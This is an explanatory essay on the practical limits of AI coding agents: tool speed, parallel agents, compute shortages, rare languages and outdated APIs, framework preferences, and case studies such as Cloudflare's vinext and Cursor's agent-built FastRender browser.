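In *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*, the programmer Dan Luu writes that when he heard OpenAI would run its best models on Cerebras chips, which are built for speed, he checked where his computer's time would go if the model were 10 to 100 times as fast. Three things that already slowed him down at times would get worse: searching files with the program ripgrep, compiling Rust code, and the operating system's handling of many small file operations.

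He then had models speed up the tools. They built a faster version of ripgrep and a modified Rust compiler that made builds from scratch much faster and repeated builds somewhat faster. Moving from a Mac to Linux helped with file operations. He estimates that the programming, which took a few hours of his time, would have taken him a year or more by himself. The results are good enough for his own use, but he says turning any of them into a product for others would take much more work.

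The limit of 2.5 isn't fixed if tools can get faster too. In the example, also making the tools four times as fast would cut the whole job to 16 minutes, a 6.3-fold gain. It helps that a few slow commands cause most of the delay. In Zhu and colleagues' records, calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time.

Some waiting is harder to remove. An agent can't speed up another company's payment service. Testing whether an unpaid court booking expires after ten minutes takes ten minutes, unless the agent gives the program a fake clock. Waiting for people takes even longer. Even with each pause capped at an hour, waiting for the developer took 64.3% of session time in Zhu and colleagues' records, so instant models and tools would have made those sessions only 1.6 times as fast. An agent that builds a whole application from a specification avoids most of these pauses,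 but the person who requested it still has to review the result.

Slow tools make applications take longer to finish and allow fewer rounds of testing in a given time, but an agent with more time could still build the same applications.

### Several agents at once

Dividing the work among several agents can also save time. One agent could write the tennis club's booking page while another writes the PDF receipts and a third writes the tests. The formula for tools applies here too. If a quarter of the work has to happen in order, such as planning the database at the start and joining the parts at the end, four agents finish 2.3 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish more than four times as fast.

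Dividing the work can also save money, because each agent has a shorter context to reread. In the earlier example, one agent that took 200 steps reread 34 million tokens. Four agents taking 50 steps each would reread 8.5 million in total, though each would also have to read the specification and any shared code. The main agent's context also stays shorter when other agents return short reports. When one of Yuan and colleagues' models delegated part of a software task to a second agent, the reports averaged about 1,700 tokens.

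The drawback of dividing work among agents is that no agent sees all of it. If the agent that writes the booking page stores times in the club's time zone and the agent that writes the receipts expects universal time, each part can pass its own tests and the receipts will still be wrong. Someone has to find such errors when the parts are combined, which adds to the work that can't be divided.

Agents can instead all attempt the same task, which avoids that problem. But four attempts use four times as much computing power, and they help only if there is a reliable way to pick one that worked. They also don't help when a model fails the same task every time, as Opus 5.5 often did on *Multi-step SWE*.

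Agents that share a server also compete for its memory. Yuan and colleagues ran a 27-billion-parameter model on two H100s and increased the number of agents working on tasks in a command line. The last column multiplies the speed by the number of agents, as if all of them were writing at the same time:

| Agents | Earlier tokens still in memory | Tokens a second per agent | Tokens a second in total |
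|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.9% | 30.1 | 451 |
| 20 | 16.8% | 17.0 | 339 |
| 25 | 19.2% | 10.3 | 258 |

With 20 agents, the contexts no longer fit in memory. The server discarded some and had to process them again when their agents came back, which slowed down the agents that were generating text. By this rough measure, going from 10 agents to 20 reduced total output by more than 40%. The effect was milder on a set of data-analysis tasks, where going from 5 agents to 10 raised total output from 171 tokens a second to 222, and going to 15 added nothing. A second server would fix the problem in both cases, so memory limits the number of parallel agents mainly because of its price.

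### The shortage of 2026

In early 2026, providers could not always get more servers. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, published that April and based largely on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that coding agents became popular faster than companies could add capacity. Traffic through OpenAI's interface for developers rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March. The hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's newest chips rose 48%, from $2.75 in February to $4.08 in April.

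Coding products were directly affected. Anthropic's developer API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, with almost 23 hours of downtime. The usual standard for cloud services, 99.99%, would have allowed 13 minutes. Some business customers switched to other providers.

Companies also began to ration long jobs. GitHub put new limits on its assistant Copilot, and the coding tool Windsurf introduced daily and weekly quotas. OpenAI started charging businesses for Codex by the token instead of by the message. Anthropic changed its session limits and temporarily doubled usage allowances during off-peak hours. Coding still fared better than some other uses. OpenAI decided to close its video generator Sora, partly to free computing power for coding and business products.

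The article's forecasts suggested that the shortage would last beyond the end of the year. The head of the cloud company Vultr said that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026, and analysts at Bank of America expected demand to exceed supply until at least 2029. Providers kept adding capacity, as Anthropic's rising spending on computing shows, but demand was growing too.

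Over the same months, the price of a given level of ability fell much faster than the price of chips rose. GPT-5.5, one of the leading models in May, scored 69.9% on Vibe Code Bench at $16.66 per application. By November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 84.7% at $0.41, about a fortieth of the price. If a 48% rise in chip rents were passed on in full, that application would cost $0.61. Similarly, Luu found that GPT-6 Astra could write a working version of the compression program zstd for about $1, less than GPT-5.6 Sol needed, and that it passed every test in more than 99% of runs.

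These are the prices companies charge, and some companies may be selling below cost to win customers. Because the benchmark is popular, developers may also have tuned newer models to do well on it. Neither seems likely to explain a fortyfold difference, but the true fall in cost could be considerably smaller.

Prices for the best models have both risen and fallen. The cost per application on Vibe Code Bench rose from $26.88 to $35.77 between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, as the score rose from 82.7% to 90.3%. The cost fell from $41.71 to $22.13 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, yet the score still rose by more than three points.

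The shortage of computing power may continue even if coding ability gets cheaper, because people then use more of that ability. Luu writes that with each better model he takes on more ambitious projects, where the model struggles again. A company that does the same may build larger applications but spend as much on computing as before.

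## Languages and frameworks with little public code

A model may lack knowledge of the language or framework a job requires, however much computing power it has. People who stress the third premise, that models learn to program from code that people wrote, expect models to succeed or fail at a task depending on how many people have written similar code.

The Stack, a public collection of code for training models, has 64 gigabytes of Python but only about one gigabyte of OCaml, a respected language with far fewer users. StarCoderBase, an older model trained on The Stack, generally did better in languages with more code in the collection.

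A shortage of examples sets a ceiling only if nothing else can make up for it, and what else a model can draw on depends on the case:

| Case | Public examples | Public documentation | Will later models know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare language, such as Ada | Few | Yes | Somewhat better, as examples accumulate |
| A framework version newer than the training cutoff | None before the cutoff | Yes | Usually |
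| A company's private framework | None | None | No |

The developer of the tennis club's application might inherit an old program in Ada, upgrade to a version of Rails released last month, or join a company that builds everything on its own framework.

### Esoteric languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests how models perform with almost no examples to learn from. It uses five esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or puzzles. GitHub has 684,596 projects labeled Python, 2,028 labeled Brainfuck and 11 labeled Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays.

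Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single symbol, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. This complete program reads two characters, adds their numeric codes and prints the character with that code:

```
,>,<[->+<]>.
```

Adding 12 and 30 takes much more code because the program also has to convert the typed digits into numbers and the result back into digits.

The benchmark has 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, and a solution must pass all six of a problem's tests. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than nine problems (11.2%), and all the solved problems were in the easiest quarter. The prompt included the language's documentation. Adding three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and allowing eight attempts instead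 of one hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra concluded that the small gain from examples reflected "a real capability ceiling".

These languages are deliberately hard to program in, and Sharma and Chopra consider this a more important reason for the low scores than the shortage of examples. The scores also don't follow the amount of public code. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has 86 projects, and solved no problems in Whitespace, which has 125.

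### The same languages with tools

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to coding agents. An agent worked through all 80 in one session and kept its files between problems. It could run its programs any number of times and submit up to three solutions to each problem. The researchers left out the fifth language, Unlambda, because its interpreter was slow.

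The table compares GPT-5.4's best score in March, from any of the five ways of prompting it, with its score as an agent:

| Language | Projects on GitHub | GPT-5.4, March | GPT-5.4 as an agent, June | Kimi K2.5 as an agent, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 5.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 31.3% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |

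GPT-5.4 ran at the same reasoning setting both times, and people had not written much new Brainfuck code in between. The apparent ceiling in March came from how the researchers ran the model.

Access to an interpreter doesn't explain the whole jump. In March, the best score on the EsoLang-Bench website for an agent with an interpreter was 13.8%, which Codex reached on Brainfuck. The later set-up also let agents reuse their files. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the code. In Python they could name the memory cells and write a routine for printing numbers once, then use it in every later problem. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one Brainfuck solution by hand, in 1,884 characters, and it failed the hidden tests. Opus then wrote a generator, which produced a 24,500-character program that passed.

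When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, Opus's Brainfuck score fell from 64 problems to 27 and GPT-5.4's from 79 to 29. Generators written in JavaScript worked almost as well as those in Python. Rust generators also worked almost as well for GPT-5.4, but Opus solved only 55 problems with them.

This rules out the simplest form of the claim, at least for short problems, because a model can write programs in a language with hardly any public code. But GPT-5.4 and Opus did so largely by turning the task into one in a widely used language, so a model may still need plenty of human code in some language, even if not in the one it has to produce.

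The original claim describes weaker models better. Kimi K2.5 scored less than two points below GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to Python projects, but averaged 11.3% on the esoteric languages, compared with GPT-5.4's 99.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only four Brainfuck problems, and extra runs of the interpreter made little difference. A company that chooses a model by its Python scores could badly overestimate how well it will work in an unusual language.

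### Rebuilding a program in another language

The esoteric problems are tiny, but ProgramBench comes close to making the same comparison for whole programs. In a side experiment, Yang and colleagues barred agents from using the original program's language, mainly to stop them from copying its source code from memory. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, scored lower. All three GPT models gained 4.2%, and the other models scored about the same as before.

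This didn't test rare languages, since nearly all the original programs are in Rust, Go, C or C++, and agents could still use Python. Python's share of the agents' programs rose from 36% to 51%, so the ban moved some programs to a language with more public code. Yang and colleagues suggest that models don't reliably know which language suits a task and their own abilities. The Claude models may have lost access to code they remembered, or they may have moved to a language that suited them less. But if memory of the original code were the main source of success, the GPT models should have done worse too.

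*MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, includes a rare language, Ada. Models have to rebuild each program twice, usually once in Go and once in Ada, without internet access or third-party libraries. The leaderboard averages the two languages together, so it doesn't show how much harder Ada is. The researchers also screened for memorised programs. Models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some that they apparently had, though Epoch AI doesn't rule out that memory helped.

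### How an outdated call arises

A model can also know a library well and still write code that fails, because the library has changed. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, give an example from Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The task was to draw a violin plot, which shows how values are distributed, and to adjust the smoothness of its outline:

```python
# The older way
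sns.violinplot(x="x", y="y", data=data, bw=1.5)

# Seaborn 0.13
sns.violinplot(x="x", y="y", data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)
```

The task specified version 0.13.0, but GPT-4o mini wrote `bw`, probably because most public examples of a long-lived function use its old form, so a model learns to predict that form. Mentioning the version number should make the new form more probable, but only if the model has learned which examples belong to which version, and code files often don't state the version they use.

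*GitChameleon 2.0* has 328 problems that require code for a specific version of one of 26 Python libraries. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, before most of the models' training cutoffs, so the benchmark measures whether a model can choose between versions it has probably seen. Leading models of early 2025 solved about half the problems. They did worst on new features and better when a function kept its name but behaved differently, perhaps because the name they had learned still worked.

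If a model had a 50% chance of correctly writing each call to a function that has changed, it would write ten such calls without a mistake about once in a thousand attempts. Many applications use that many changed functions. This isn't a hard limit, because developers can train the next model on newer code, and an agent can correct its mistakes when it runs the program.

Svelte, a framework for web pages, illustrates how long models take to catch up. Version 5 came out in October 2024 and changed how a program marks values that the page should keep up to date:

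| Svelte 4 | Svelte 5 |
|---|---|
| `let count = 0` | `let count = $state(0)` |
| `$: double = count * 2` | `const double = $derived(count * 2)` |

The developer Stanislav Khromov built SvelteBench to find out which models write correct Svelte 5 code. In December 2025, fourteen months after Svelte 5's release, Khromov (2025), in *This AI model writes Svelte 5 code PERFECTLY*, found that most models still struggled with it, though he thought one had mastered it. He attributed the problem to a shortage of examples in the models' training data. This shortage is a nuisance for developers who have to use the newest version, but it only limits how quickly models improve, and developers can often get around it by giving the model the documentation.

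### What models know about Rails

Rails, by contrast, has a very large amount of public code. According to Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI*, models have learned from decades of this code how the parts of an application fit together, and the framework's fixed conventions keep the models' changes consistent. The organisation is promoting its own product. Its tests compare models with one another, not Rails with a less common framework, but they do measure how much models remember.

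*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested eight models on 21 tasks in Writebook, an existing Rails application, and ran each task three times. The tasks include bug reports, security findings and feature requests. Each can be solved neatly with one built-in Rails feature that the task description never names. Hidden tests check only whether the application behaves correctly, so a model that writes its own replacement for the feature can still pass.

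By September the team had tested 17 models. These are three of them:

| Model | Runs solved | Runs in which the model recalled the Rails feature |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 32% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76% | 8% |

Qwen is small enough for some people to run on their own computers. Fable 5.1 recalled the right Rails feature five times as often as Qwen but solved only about a fifth more runs. Ruby on Rails (2026) reports that Qwen's recall was the lowest of any model so far. Qwen seems to have learned few of Rails' less common features and to rely on general programming ability instead.

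In the first round, models succeeded in 92% of runs where they recalled the feature, 87% of runs where they wrote a replacement without coming across it, and 64% of runs where they came across it but used something else. The tasks differ in difficulty, so ignoring the feature may not have caused the failures in the last group. Still, the five-point gap between the first two groups suggests that not knowing a feature rarely prevented a model from solving the task. When a model writes a replacement, however, the team has to maintain code that the Rails developers would otherwise have maintained.

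A large supply of public code didn't guarantee good recall either. Kryukov and Petrov mention `quote_column_name`, a function for writing database queries safely that is nearly as old as the part of Rails it belongs to. No model before Fable 5.1 had brought it up unprompted. Some functions in a popular framework can appear in very little code, so even Rails developers sometimes work with functions that a model knows little about.

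### Documentation, search and error messages

An agent can fill gaps in its knowledge while it works. It can check a function's current name in the documentation before writing the call. Search helps it find the relevant page, though that page may describe the wrong version. Compilers and tests report mistakes after the agent makes them, sometimes with the correction. For example, if a developer mixes Svelte's old and new syntax in one component, the compiler rejects the old `$:` line and its error message lists the replacements.

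Misra and colleagues measured how much two of these aids helped. In the first experiment, a search system chose three pages of documentation for each problem. In the second, a model that failed got the error message from one sample test and could try again:

| Model | Alone | With documentation | With an error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
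| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |

Error messages raised scores by 11 to 34 percentage points across all models. GPT-4.1 nano gained the most, rising from 33.8% to 67.7% and overtaking larger models that had started well ahead. Some of this gain came from seeing the problem again and getting a hint about what the tests would check. Models also improved more on the sample tests than on the hidden ones, so part of the correction was specific to the error they had seen.

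The search found only about half of the relevant pages, so documentation would probably have helped more with a better search. Web search could even lower the score. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems directly, but only 23.9% as an agent with a web search tool, and 33.2% when the agent could also run its code. The agent's harness may account for some of the loss. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well search better.

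Other experiments also favour tools over reading. *Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (2025) compared four aids, including document search and feedback on the generated code, and singled out letting the model call tools as particularly effective. With the esoteric languages, Sharma and colleagues tried to pass on what the strongest agents had learned. They gave weaker agents either written advice (use a generator, build reusable parts, test locally) or the advice together with a small library of working Python code for building generators. The library contained no solutions to the problems. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

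| Agent | Alone | With written advice | With advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini apparently could follow the strategy but couldn't build the parts required for it. This suggests that a team with an unusual framework may help an agent more by giving it a few pieces of working code than a long description. Haiku's results show that working code won't help every model.

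In the Rails tests, providing documentation made even less difference to the score. Kryukov and Petrov gave GPT-5.6 Luna the Rails guides, the reference documentation and directions to the relevant pages. Luna then used the built-in features more often but solved hardly any more tasks. Without the documentation, raising Luna's reasoning setting increased its score from 73% to about 86%, and a still higher setting increased it to 89%. Most of Luna's failures on these tasks had causes other than missing facts about Rails, which fits with the small difference between runs that recalled the feature and runs that didn't.

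Supplying documentation also costs money, because the agent rereads its context at every step. If a framework's manual is 100,000 tokens long and the job takes 200 steps, the agent rereads 20 million tokens. At the price of the Claude Opus models in Zhu and colleagues' study of coding sessions, that would add about $10 to the job. A single page of 2,000 tokens would add about 20 cents. A company can afford to put the whole manual in the agent's context for a large job, but for routine changes it would be better to let the agent look up pages as it needs them.

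### Private frameworks and unusual code

Waiting for the next model doesn't help with a private framework, because the framework's code never becomes public. Private frameworks are also difficult to study, because researchers can't publish a benchmark of one without making it public. Sharma and colleagues say the practical reason for testing esoteric languages is that they stand in for internal languages, configuration files and tool conventions.

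Esoteric languages are an imperfect substitute for private frameworks. An esoteric language's rules are public, complete and short, and an interpreter can check a program in seconds. A company's framework may have an outdated manual, and running it may require a database and three other services. But most private frameworks use an ordinary language. If the framework is in Python, the agent's training already covers most of what it reads, and the company's existing applications contain hundreds of working examples. An ordinary private framework should therefore be much easier than Brainfuck for a capable agent, though no experiment described here has tested this.

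Coding agents can struggle with code that departs from common practice, even when they can read all of it. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released nanochat, a small program for training a chat model. He had written nearly all of it by hand because the coding agents he tried hindered him more than they helped. He thought the code might be too unlike what they had been trained on. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that month, he said that nanochat had its own way of keeping several chips synchronised during training, but the agents kept trying to use the standard method from PyTorch, a popular machine learning framework.

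Here the agents had Karpathy's version in front of them, so they didn't lack information. Like GPT-4o mini with `bw`, they fell back on the standard method, presumably because they had seen it so often. More documentation won't necessarily help an agent that ignores the code it has, but training that rewards working within an existing project might.

In January 2026 Karpathy wrote on X that he had done about 80% of his coding by hand and with autocomplete in November, but that agents were doing about 80% of it by December. He still found that they made wrong assumptions and overcomplicated things. He was describing his work in general, so this doesn't show that agents had become good at code as unusual as nanochat. But his October complaint is weak evidence for a lasting limit, since he changed how he worked within about two months.

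In the Rails tests, a model that fails to recall a feature can usually write a replacement that passes, but in a private framework a working replacement may still break a company rule. For example, a company may require every payment to go through an internal service that keeps records for its auditors. Code that bypasses the service is wrong even if it charges the customer correctly. The agent gets no error message, and the rule may not be in the manual because everyone on the team knows it. The agent might infer the rule from the company's other applications. Otherwise, someone who knows it has to write it down or turn it into a test.

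## The frameworks models choose and the ones they write

A framework could hold a model back even if the model knows it perfectly. One argument is that models favour well-known tools and the applications they write become training data for later models, so better tools never gain enough users to compete. Another is that an application can do only what its framework allows, so a model that builds on existing frameworks can't get past their limits, however good it becomes.

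### Python by default

In *LLMs Love Python*, Twist, Syme and colleagues (2025) gave eight models released between 2022 and 2024 coding tasks that didn't specify a programming language. On standard practice problems, the models used Python 90–97% of the time. The researchers then described five projects for which Python is usually a poor choice, such as a trading platform that has to react with very little delay, and collected 100 answers per model for each. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). Rust, which the researchers considered suitable for four of the five projects, doesn't appear in the results.

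Across the project tasks, the languages that models used contradicted their own recommendations 83% of the time. GPT-4o mini, for example, ranked Python fifth among languages for the trading platform but wrote all 100 of its versions in Python.

Their choice of libraries was similarly narrow. No model used more than 39 different libraries on 526 varied Python problems. The models used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, in solutions to 192 of the 301 problems whose reference solution doesn't need it. For tables of data, they relied on pandas and never used Polars, a newer library that does much the same job.

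A developer can override these preferences by asking for Rust or Polars, so they matter most to people who don't know enough about the alternatives to ask for them.

### How much worse models do with unpopular tools

Asking for an unpopular tool may not help if the model uses it badly. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, tested this with 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. (The Matthew effect is the tendency of the rich to get richer.) Five models had one attempt at each problem in each of nine languages. These are some of the results for DeepSeek-V3, the best of the five:

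| Language | Popular GitHub projects | All problems solved | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8% | 89% | 59% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2% | 84% | 47% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3% | 49% | 5% |
| Racket | 450 | 20.8% | 43% | 5% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that models do much better in popular programming languages, and that the gap grows with problem difficulty. They put the gap on hard problems at 58 to 95 percentage points, but the upper figure can't be right, because no model in their results solved more than 59% of the hard problems in any language. For DeepSeek-V3, the gap between Python and the two rarest languages is about 55 points.

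The table also shows that a language doesn't need to be as common as Python for a model to write it well. Rust has about a fifth as many popular projects, yet the share of problems DeepSeek-V3 solved in it was only nine points lower. The large drop comes between Rust and Erlang. If this holds for frameworks, a new one needs a moderate amount of public code before models can use it well, but not as much as the market leader has.

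The models also had no compiler. In Erlang, 95% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures were programs that didn't compile, and a coding agent would discover those errors as soon as it ran the compiler. The results on esoteric languages showed that a strong agent with tools can do far better than the same model answering in one attempt.

Gu and colleagues tested frameworks with coding agents. Cursor and CodeBuddy, both running Claude Sonnet 4, and GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5, built 17 ordinary applications, such as a library management system, in six combinations of frameworks. The experimenter passed error messages back to the agent but gave no other help. With Django, or with React and Express, most applications worked within three attempts. With Svelte and FastAPI, or with SolidJS and Actix, many took more than five attempts or never worked. In separate tasks, agents needed one or two rounds of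 correction with mainstream tools and often five to ten with niche ones.

Popularity can't be the whole explanation. Svelte and FastAPI are each about as popular as Django, judging by the researchers' count of GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. Svelte had also changed its syntax less than a year before GPT-5 came out, which may explain some of the failures.

### From preference to popularity

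All these results come from models released by 2025. Newer models seem to use Python less often, at least on larger jobs. Agents wrote 36% of their ProgramBench programs in Python, far below 90%, but the tasks are too different for the two figures to measure a trend.

The loop closes only if the models' preferences also change which tools people use. Gu and colleagues treat this as an open question, because popular tools were already attracting more users before coding assistants existed. When Twist and colleagues did their study, Polars was gaining GitHub stars twice as fast as pandas, even though no model in the study ever chose Polars. But stars measure interest more than use, and in early 2025 models wrote a smaller share of the world's code than they do now.

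In an experiment at Cursor, which makes the coding tool, agents moved part of the company's own code in the other direction, from Solid, a less common framework for web pages, to React, the most popular one. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that this took just over three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result passed the automatic tests but still needed careful review. One company's decision is weak evidence about the industry, but it does show that replacing a framework is becoming something a company can try. Easier switching helps popular tools when developers leave niche ones, but it would equally help a better new one.

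A small calculation shows how strong the loop would have to be. Suppose developers left to themselves would start a share q of new projects with the newer framework, and models choose the framework for a share a of all projects and always pick the older one. The newer framework's share of new projects is then

q × (1 − a)

If q is 40% and models choose for half of all projects, the newcomer gets 20% of new projects instead of 40%. If models choose for 90%, it gets 4%. The newcomer spreads more slowly but still accumulates code for later models to learn from. It does worse if developers also start avoiding tools their agents handle badly, because q then falls too.

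Even a complete loop would limit the variety of tools more than the quality of applications. If every model built everything in React and Rails, the applications could still install, run and meet their specifications. The loop would limit how far models can improve at coding only if it kept out tools that could do something the popular ones can't.

### What a framework can rule out

Frameworks restrict an application in two main ways. First, a framework may lack a feature. If Rails had no way to send text messages, the tennis club's developer could add a library or write that part herself. Second, a framework may add a fixed overhead to every application, such as extra code that each visitor's browser has to download. She can't remove that overhead by improving her own code.

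Neither restriction limits what a developer can program in principle. A framework is a program in a general-purpose language such as Ruby or JavaScript, so a developer could write the same functionality herself. She normally wouldn't, because writing a replacement for Rails might take years. The restriction has therefore always been one of time and effort, and it loosens if models make replacements quick and easy to write.

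### Rebuilding Next.js

In February 2026 Cloudflare, a company that hosts websites, tried to replace Next.js, the most popular framework built on React. Next.js applications were awkward to run on Cloudflare's servers. During development they ran only in Node.js, a different environment from Cloudflare's, so developers needed workarounds to test code that used the company's storage services. Cloudflare had already helped build a tool that converted Next.js's output, but new versions of Next.js kept breaking it.

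*How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how Faulkner, an engineering manager, directed Claude to write a replacement for Next.js called vinext. He spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude, then gave it one task at a time, ran the tests and returned any errors. The first commit (a saved set of changes) dates from 13 February, and basic pages worked that evening. By the third day, vinext could put applications on Cloudflare's servers. The project took less than a week and more than 800 sessions, and cost about $1,100 in tokens. Cloudflare had tried once before, without AI, and failed.

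At launch, vinext covered 94% of the functions that Next.js 16 offers to developers. Faulkner compared the two on one application with 33 routes (kinds of page address):

| Framework | Time to build | Code sent to the browser |
|---|---|---|
| Next.js 16 | 7.38 s | 168.9 KB |
| vinext with Vite 7 | 4.64 s | 74.0 KB |
| vinext with Vite 8 | 1.67 s | 72.9 KB |

The last column shows a fixed overhead of the kind described above, and changing the framework removed more than half of it. Some of that reduction may disappear as vinext gains the functions it still lacks. Most of the speedup came from version 8 of Vite, an existing build tool that vinext uses to turn source code into files a browser can load.

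Vinext couldn't build static pages in advance, so Faulkner advised owners of purely static sites to use another framework. Some of the model's changes looked right but didn't match what Next.js does, and he had to correct the model regularly. He called the project experimental, although a US government team was already using it for a test version of CIO.gov. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out that he gave this warning midway through a triumphant announcement.

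Critics questioned how much Claude had built. InfoQ (2026) quotes one who argued that no human could have read the code in a week, and another who credited Next.js's own tests, which Faulkner had copied. A third took his remark that vinext is about 95% "pure Vite" to mean that the real achievement was Vite. But Faulkner was explaining that little of vinext is specific to Cloudflare, so the figure isn't an estimate of how much code came from elsewhere. The broader criticism is fair, and he largely agrees with it. He says the project needed Vite, the tests, the thorough documentation and a capable model.

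He also argues that people built layers of frameworks because nobody could keep a whole system in mind, and he expects many of these layers to disappear now that a model can write directly from a specification. Vinext is weak evidence for this, since it replaced one layer and kept the ones below it, Vite and React. It also kept Next.js's interface so that existing applications could move to it, which extends the reach of an already popular design. Cloudflare's next large project also relies on an existing framework. *Introducing EmDash* (2026) announces a successor to the publishing system WordPress. The company's agents had been working on it for two months, and it runs on the framework Astro.

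### A browser written by agents

In January 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that agents had built a web browser in a week without human intervention. His post said that it "kind of works" and drew more than six million views, according to Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. A browser is a demanding test because it has to read web pages, lay them out, draw them and run their programs. Its required behavior is also unusually well specified.

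Lin, the engineer behind the project, reports that hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code. He said in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. Planning agents divided up the work, and other agents did the coding. Lin says the project used trillions of tokens but doesn't give a price. Each trillion would cost $500,000 at the discounted rate for rereading text in the earlier Claude Opus example. Cursor mainly used OpenAI's models, so its bill may have been quite different.

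The browser, FastRender, was far from finished. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, found that the published code had no build instructions and was failing its automatic checks. After Cursor fixed both problems, he could run the browser, but it drew pages with visible errors. When Lin demonstrated it later that week, Wikipedia and CNN loaded slowly but were usable. JavaScript, the language of most programs on web pages, didn't work because an agent had switched it off while other agents were still building support for it. Lin said Cursor had never meant the browser for real use.

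The sharpest dispute was about whether the agents had written the FastRender browser "from scratch". nindalf, a commenter on Hacker News, quotes Truell as claiming that it had its own HTML parser and JavaScript engine, then lists three existing packages that the code relied on: html5ever for reading HTML, cssparser for reading style rules and rquickjs for running JavaScript. The first two come from Servo, a browser that Mozilla began, and nindalf concludes that FastRender was just Servo with extra steps.

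In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin admits that agents used existing packages for some parts they could have written, and blames his instructions, which hadn't said what was allowed. He told Willison that one agent added a ready-made JavaScript engine so that it could keep working while others wrote the browser's own. The agents also copied in Taffy, a library that arranges elements in rows and grids, and modified it. Truell's description was therefore wrong about important parts. But "just Servo" overstates how much the agents borrowed, since reading HTML and style rules is only the start of a browser's work, and the three packages don't do the rest.

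The agents didn't need these packages to succeed. In a later run, Lin named the libraries they weren't allowed to use, and he says this solved the problem. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a smaller attempt by an independent developer, who worked with a single agent for three days and built a browser in 20,000 lines of Rust. It displays pages without any outside Rust packages, though it leaves the drawing of text and images to the operating system. It is much less ambitious than FastRender, but it has about one eightieth as much code.

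A program that agents write can restrict later work just as an old framework does. FastRender's own structure was a more serious obstacle than any borrowed library. The first simple version settled on a design that couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin again blames on the original specification. Agents later reorganised the code into many separate packages, which badly broke the project, but they had it working again within a few days.

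### Libraries that agents write for other agents

Rebuilding an existing tool is easier than designing one that others can use. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests library design with a benchmark called LibraryDesignBench. An agent receives a list of what a library must do and a few examples of its use, but has to choose the design itself. One task is to design a Rust library that reads the options a user types after a command. Three cheaper models then write programs with the finished library. The benchmark has 15 libraries to design and 242 programs to write.

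The score for each program combines correctness and brevity:

score = q² × r

Here q is the share of tests that the program passes. The value r compares its size and complexity with those of an expert's program, and can't exceed 1. A program that passes every test but is one and a half times as large as the expert's scores 0.67. One that matches the expert's size but passes only 80% of the tests scores 0.64. The table multiplies the averages for scores and brevity by 100:

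| Library | Score | Tests passed | Brevity (r) | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6% | 64.5 | $0.17 |
| Established human-written library | 46.6 | 85.4% | 61.5 | $0.24 |
| By GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 85.7% | 58.7 | $0.16 |
| None | 34.4 | 86.4% | 46.3 | $0.10 |
| By DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | 84.9% | 42.0 | $0.18 |

Other agents did slightly better with Opus 5.5's libraries than with established ones, but libraries hardly affected correctness. Agents without a library passed as many tests as the others, at the lowest cost, but wrote longer programs. This partly supports Faulkner's view that models need fewer layers than people do. However, the researchers included only problems that an agent could solve without a library, and the programs are small. Longer programs also leave more code to maintain.

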